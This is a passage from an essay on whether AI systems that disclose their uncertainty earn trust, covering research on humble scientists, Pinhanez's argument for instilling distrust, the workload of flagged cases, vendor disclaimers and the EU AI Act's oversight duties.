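The experiments with hedges and confidence scores tested whether people use an AI's advice well. Knowles and colleagues hope that honesty about a system's limits will also help people trust it. They write that being forthright does not necessarily reduce trust and should not. They quote the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who says that "Speaking truthfully does not damage trust, it creates a climate for trust," but they cite no experiment.

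Sometimes trust should fall. A recruiter who thinks a ranking tool is right 95% of the time should rely on it less after learning that the figure is 80%. O'Neill's remark is easier to defend if it is about trust in the speaker. The recruiter may rely less on the tool's next ranking and still think better of the company for publishing the figure.

### Whose trust?

Showing an AI system's uncertainty can affect the decision-maker's trust in the system, the decision subject's trust in the process and the public's trust in AI, and not always in the same direction. Suppose a hiring tool flags its assessment of an applicant as uncertain and passes her file to a recruiter, who rejects her. The recruiter may now trust the tool less, or trust it more on the files it did not flag. The applicant, if anyone tells her about the flag, may be glad that a person read her file, or angry that the company rejected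 her when its own software gave an uncertain result. A newspaper reader who hears about the tool may conclude that the company is careful, or that hiring software does not work.

Researchers have mostly tested whether decision-makers trust the AI. People agreed less with the AI when Kim and colleagues added first-person hedges, which counts against O'Neill's remark if trust means agreement. The hiring prototype shows its uncertainty only to recruiters, so this cannot earn the trust of applicants who never learn of it. An employer could test applicants' reactions by telling a random half of those refused that the software's result was uncertain and a person had decided, then asking all the refused applicants how fair the process was.

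Public trust could improve without any display of doubt. If misrecognition causes distrust, as Knowles and colleagues believe, a lender that wrongly refuses fewer people should gradually become less distrusted, even if it never tells borrowers about its uncertainty. That would support their theory but not O'Neill's remark.

### What people make of humble scientists

The nearest experimental support comes from research on trust in people. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 2,034 participants. They define intellectual humility as awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs might be limited or wrong. In the first study, people who rated scientists as humbler also rated them as more trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.62. This correlation may arise because people who already trust scientists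 think well of them in every respect, so the other four studies were experiments.

In one of these experiments, 317 people read an article about an invented scientist, Susan Moore, who was researching treatments for long COVID. In the humble version, a colleague described her as unafraid to admit when she did not yet know something, and in the arrogant version, as unafraid to assert what she knew. A neutral version included neither description. On a seven-point scale, readers rated her trustworthiness at 6.43 in the humble version, 6.17 in the neutral one and 5.62 in the arrogant one. The difference between humble and neutral was not statistically significant. In the next experiment, a humble scientist did earn more trust than a neutral one (6.46 against 5.98), but readers did not reliably believe the research more. The fourth study had no neutral version.

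These results are better evidence that arrogance reduces trust than that humility increases it. An experiment on physicians that Koetke and colleagues cite has the same limitation, because it compared "very humble" doctors with "not humble" ones. A hiring tool that prints only a score seems closer to the neutral article than to the arrogant one, so showing its uncertainty may gain it little trust. A chatbot that states wrong answers fluently might gain more.

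The last study is the most relevant because it compared specific ways of being humble with a neutral interview. Its 679 participants read a scientist's account of research on taking a break from social media.

| What the interview added | Trust in the scientist | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal humility, such as sharing credit | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
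| Limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

None of the additions significantly raised trust in the scientist, perhaps because it was already above six out of seven. Describing the limits of the research significantly lowered belief in it, which may have been sensible, since the scientist had just given readers reasons for caution. An AI company that discloses its system's limits might likewise keep its reputation for honesty while its users believe the system less.

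Any benefit for scientists may also not carry over to software. Koetke and colleagues measured trustworthiness as a combination of expertise, benevolence and integrity. In the long COVID experiment, which version of the article people read accounted for 19% of the variation in their ratings of benevolence, 13% for integrity and 6% for expertise. Humility therefore affected people's view of the scientist's motives more than of her competence. Software has no motives, and a recruiter mostly needs to know how competent it is.

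People could still credit the company with good motives. But "I may be wrong" is weak evidence of good faith, because a company can attach it to every reply at almost no risk, while a scientist who admits ignorance puts her reputation at some risk. A published error rate would be better evidence, because it could lose the company customers.

### The case for less trust

Claudio Pinhanez, a researcher at IBM in Brazil, argues in *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations* (2021) that the best way to make AI trustworthy is to get users to trust it less. This is a position paper and reports no experiment.

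Pinhanez argues that modern AI reproduces human judgements of similarity, often inaccurately, and that companies present the results as facts. He searched Google for the size of the world economy. In English, the answer was about 84.5 trillion dollars. In Portuguese, it was 226 trillion, because the software had matched his question to a sentence about total wealth, a different quantity. Labelling the figure "a related answer" would have warned him.

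His first guideline is to disclose realistic estimates of uncertainty. These should account for faulty labels and changed conditions, such as the start of the pandemic, as well as the model's own probabilities. He also wants interfaces to make people question the results, for example by showing them the system's mistakes, and to withhold any explanation that raises users' confidence. He argues that people can rarely explain why two objects seem to be the same colour, so there are no real reasons behind the output of a machine that imitates such judgements. A well-phrased explanation would therefore, in his view, persuade people without informing them. He makes an exception for explanations that help professionals build, approve or audit a system.

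The guideline on explanations could make it harder for people to challenge a wrongful refusal, the harm that Humble AI is meant to reduce. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her three missed payments counted against her. She can then reply that she was in hospital, and the explanation may also lower her confidence in the decision. As Pinhanez words it, the guideline rules out only explanations that increase trust, so it would allow one that lowers it, but a designer cannot always predict which effect an explanation will have.

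It seems to help if people can check the explanation against something they know. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, precise descriptions led people to reject more of the AI's wrong moves but hardly any more of its right ones. General distrust would have led them to reject more of both.

Pinhanez cites an experiment in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred a human, even when they had evidence that the algorithm performed better. He uses it as evidence that exposing errors creates distrust, but it also shows why distrust is a risky goal. Some professionals already distrust AI too much, like the dermatologists who usually kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Maximin Lange, a co-author of the BODHI papers, told Managed Healthcare Executive that the goal is for AI to earn clinicians' trust by being honest about what it does and does not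 know.

### Who has time for the doubtful cases?

Flagged cases create work. If a recruiter spends three minutes on an ordinary profile and ten on an uncertain one, which needs closer reading, then adding ten uncertain profiles to a list of 50 ordinary ones increases the review time from two and a half hours to four hours and ten minutes. A recruiter who fills 12 jobs a month would need another 20 hours. If the extra profiles took only three minutes each, the recruiter would need another six.

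The employer may not pay for the extra time. If the recruiter has to read all 60 profiles in the original 150 minutes, each gets two and a half minutes instead of three. If she still reads only 50, ten uncertain candidates replace ten she would otherwise have considered. Adding the uncertain candidates is worthwhile only if some of them are people she should not have missed, and Nair and colleagues have no data on that.

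Doctors have a similar problem. Lange says disagreeing with a fluent system takes a lot of mental effort, especially during a busy shift. He and his colleagues saw models give the same confidence score to a patient from an unfamiliar setting as to a textbook case. He argues that the burden of communicating uncertainty belongs to the system.

He is right about detecting the doubt. A doctor usually cannot know which patients were missing from the training data, while the developer can find out. But once the warning appears, the doctor still has to take a fuller history, order a scan or call a specialist. The developer can reduce that work by flagging fewer, better-chosen cases and giving the reason for each flag, such as a lack of older patients in the data. Some work will remain, so a hospital that buys a system that shows its doubt also has to give its staff time to respond.

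### When a warning protects the vendor

A warning can also change who seems at fault. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, and a doctor needs five minutes to check a flagged scan.

| Where the warning appears | Scans with a warning | Errors with a warning | Errors without one | Time to check the flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 83 hours |
| The most doubtful scans | 100 | 30 | 20 | 8 hours |

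A disclaimer on every scan doesn't help the doctor choose which ones to check, because the error rate among flagged scans is the same 5% as among all scans. Few hospitals could spare the 83 hours needed to check them all, so doctors would learn to ignore the disclaimer. Yet whenever a patient complained, the vendor could point out that it had warned the doctor. Selective warnings are much more useful, because 30% of the flagged scans are wrong, but they leave 20 errors for which the vendor gave no warning. A vendor mainly worried about complaints would therefore have reason to put the disclaimer on every scan.

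Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify a related incentive in European law. Under the EU's AI Act, providers (the companies that develop AI systems) must help human reviewers avoid over-relying on those systems. A provider might comply by telling reviewers that it doubts the output, which could lead them to overrule it too often. The resulting mistakes would harm deployers (the organisations that use the system) and decision subjects, whose rights might be violated, but not the provider.

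Records of the review could increase the human's share of the blame. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check time stamps for signs that a reviewer was not paying attention. A recruiter who spent 20 seconds on a flagged profile would look careless, even if her employer had given her only an hour to read 60 profiles. An investigator would also need to see her workload.

In hiring, a recruiter is also more likely to be blamed for choosing a bad candidate than for rejecting a good one. If she ignores a warning and the new employee does badly, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody learns how a rejected candidate would have done. Her safest response to "uncertain" is therefore to reject the candidate, which would make misrecognition more common. To avoid this, an employer would have to check some of the rejections too, perhaps by giving a random sample of flagged candidates a blind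 interview.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview classes as high-risk both software that sorts CVs for recruitment and credit scoring that can deny people a loan. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class merely by adding human oversight.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. National Law Review puts employment and credit tools in the earlier group and medical devices in the later one. The Act will cover a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply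 by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool released in November 2027 without these duties, as long as the vendor does not significantly change its design.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a system's instructions to state its expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. When appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups. Under the text on the Commission's *Article 14* page, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much.

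| Duty | Would showing uncertainty for each case satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| State expected accuracy and what could change it | No, this needs test results for the whole system |
| Describe performance for particular groups, when appropriate | No, for the same reason |
| Help people interpret the output | Partly, if the signal is sound and the instructions explain it |
| Enable reviewers to understand the system's limits | Partly, since some limits never appear in a score |
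| Enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias | Possibly, if the display changes how they work |
| Let reviewers disregard or override the output | No, they need the controls to do so |

Neither article explicitly requires a system to show its uncertainty about each person. A provider could put an accuracy figure in the manual and show recruiters only scores, as long as recruiters could still interpret and oversee them properly. The humble hiring prototype also would not comply just by displaying rank sets, which do not show how often the ranking is right.

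It is less clear whether a general disclaimer would satisfy the duty on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to post a notice. They argue that a notice is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether it is effective without checking. The duty is not yet in force, so no court has ruled on their reading. That reading would also be hard to enforce, because one bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer was biased. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic.

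Technical standards may settle some of this, since a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one standard, on quality management. A draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards institute DIN, was open for public comment until 7 October. Its contents page lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. If the final version requires such tests, a disclaimer alone is unlikely to be enough.

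Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the only psychological bias the Act names is automation bias, over-relying on a system's output, although people can also trust an algorithm too little. The duty on automation bias would therefore give a provider no reason to stop making recruiters needlessly suspicious of its system's output, though the provider might still breach its duty to help them interpret that output correctly.

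A warning does not turn an automated decision into a human one. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the lender's final decision had rested decisively on the score, even if a person could formally decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could still count as automated even if everyone had met the AI Act's duties on awareness. This may apply when a loan officer sees a score marked "uncertain" and follows it anyway.

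Articles 13 and 14 give the applicant little directly, because the information goes to the deployer and its reviewers. Article 86 lets some people ask the deployer to explain a decision that has seriously affected them. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. That explanation could include the software's uncertainty, but the summary does not mention it. An employer that wanted to earn an applicant's trust could tell her about the uncertainty before she asked.
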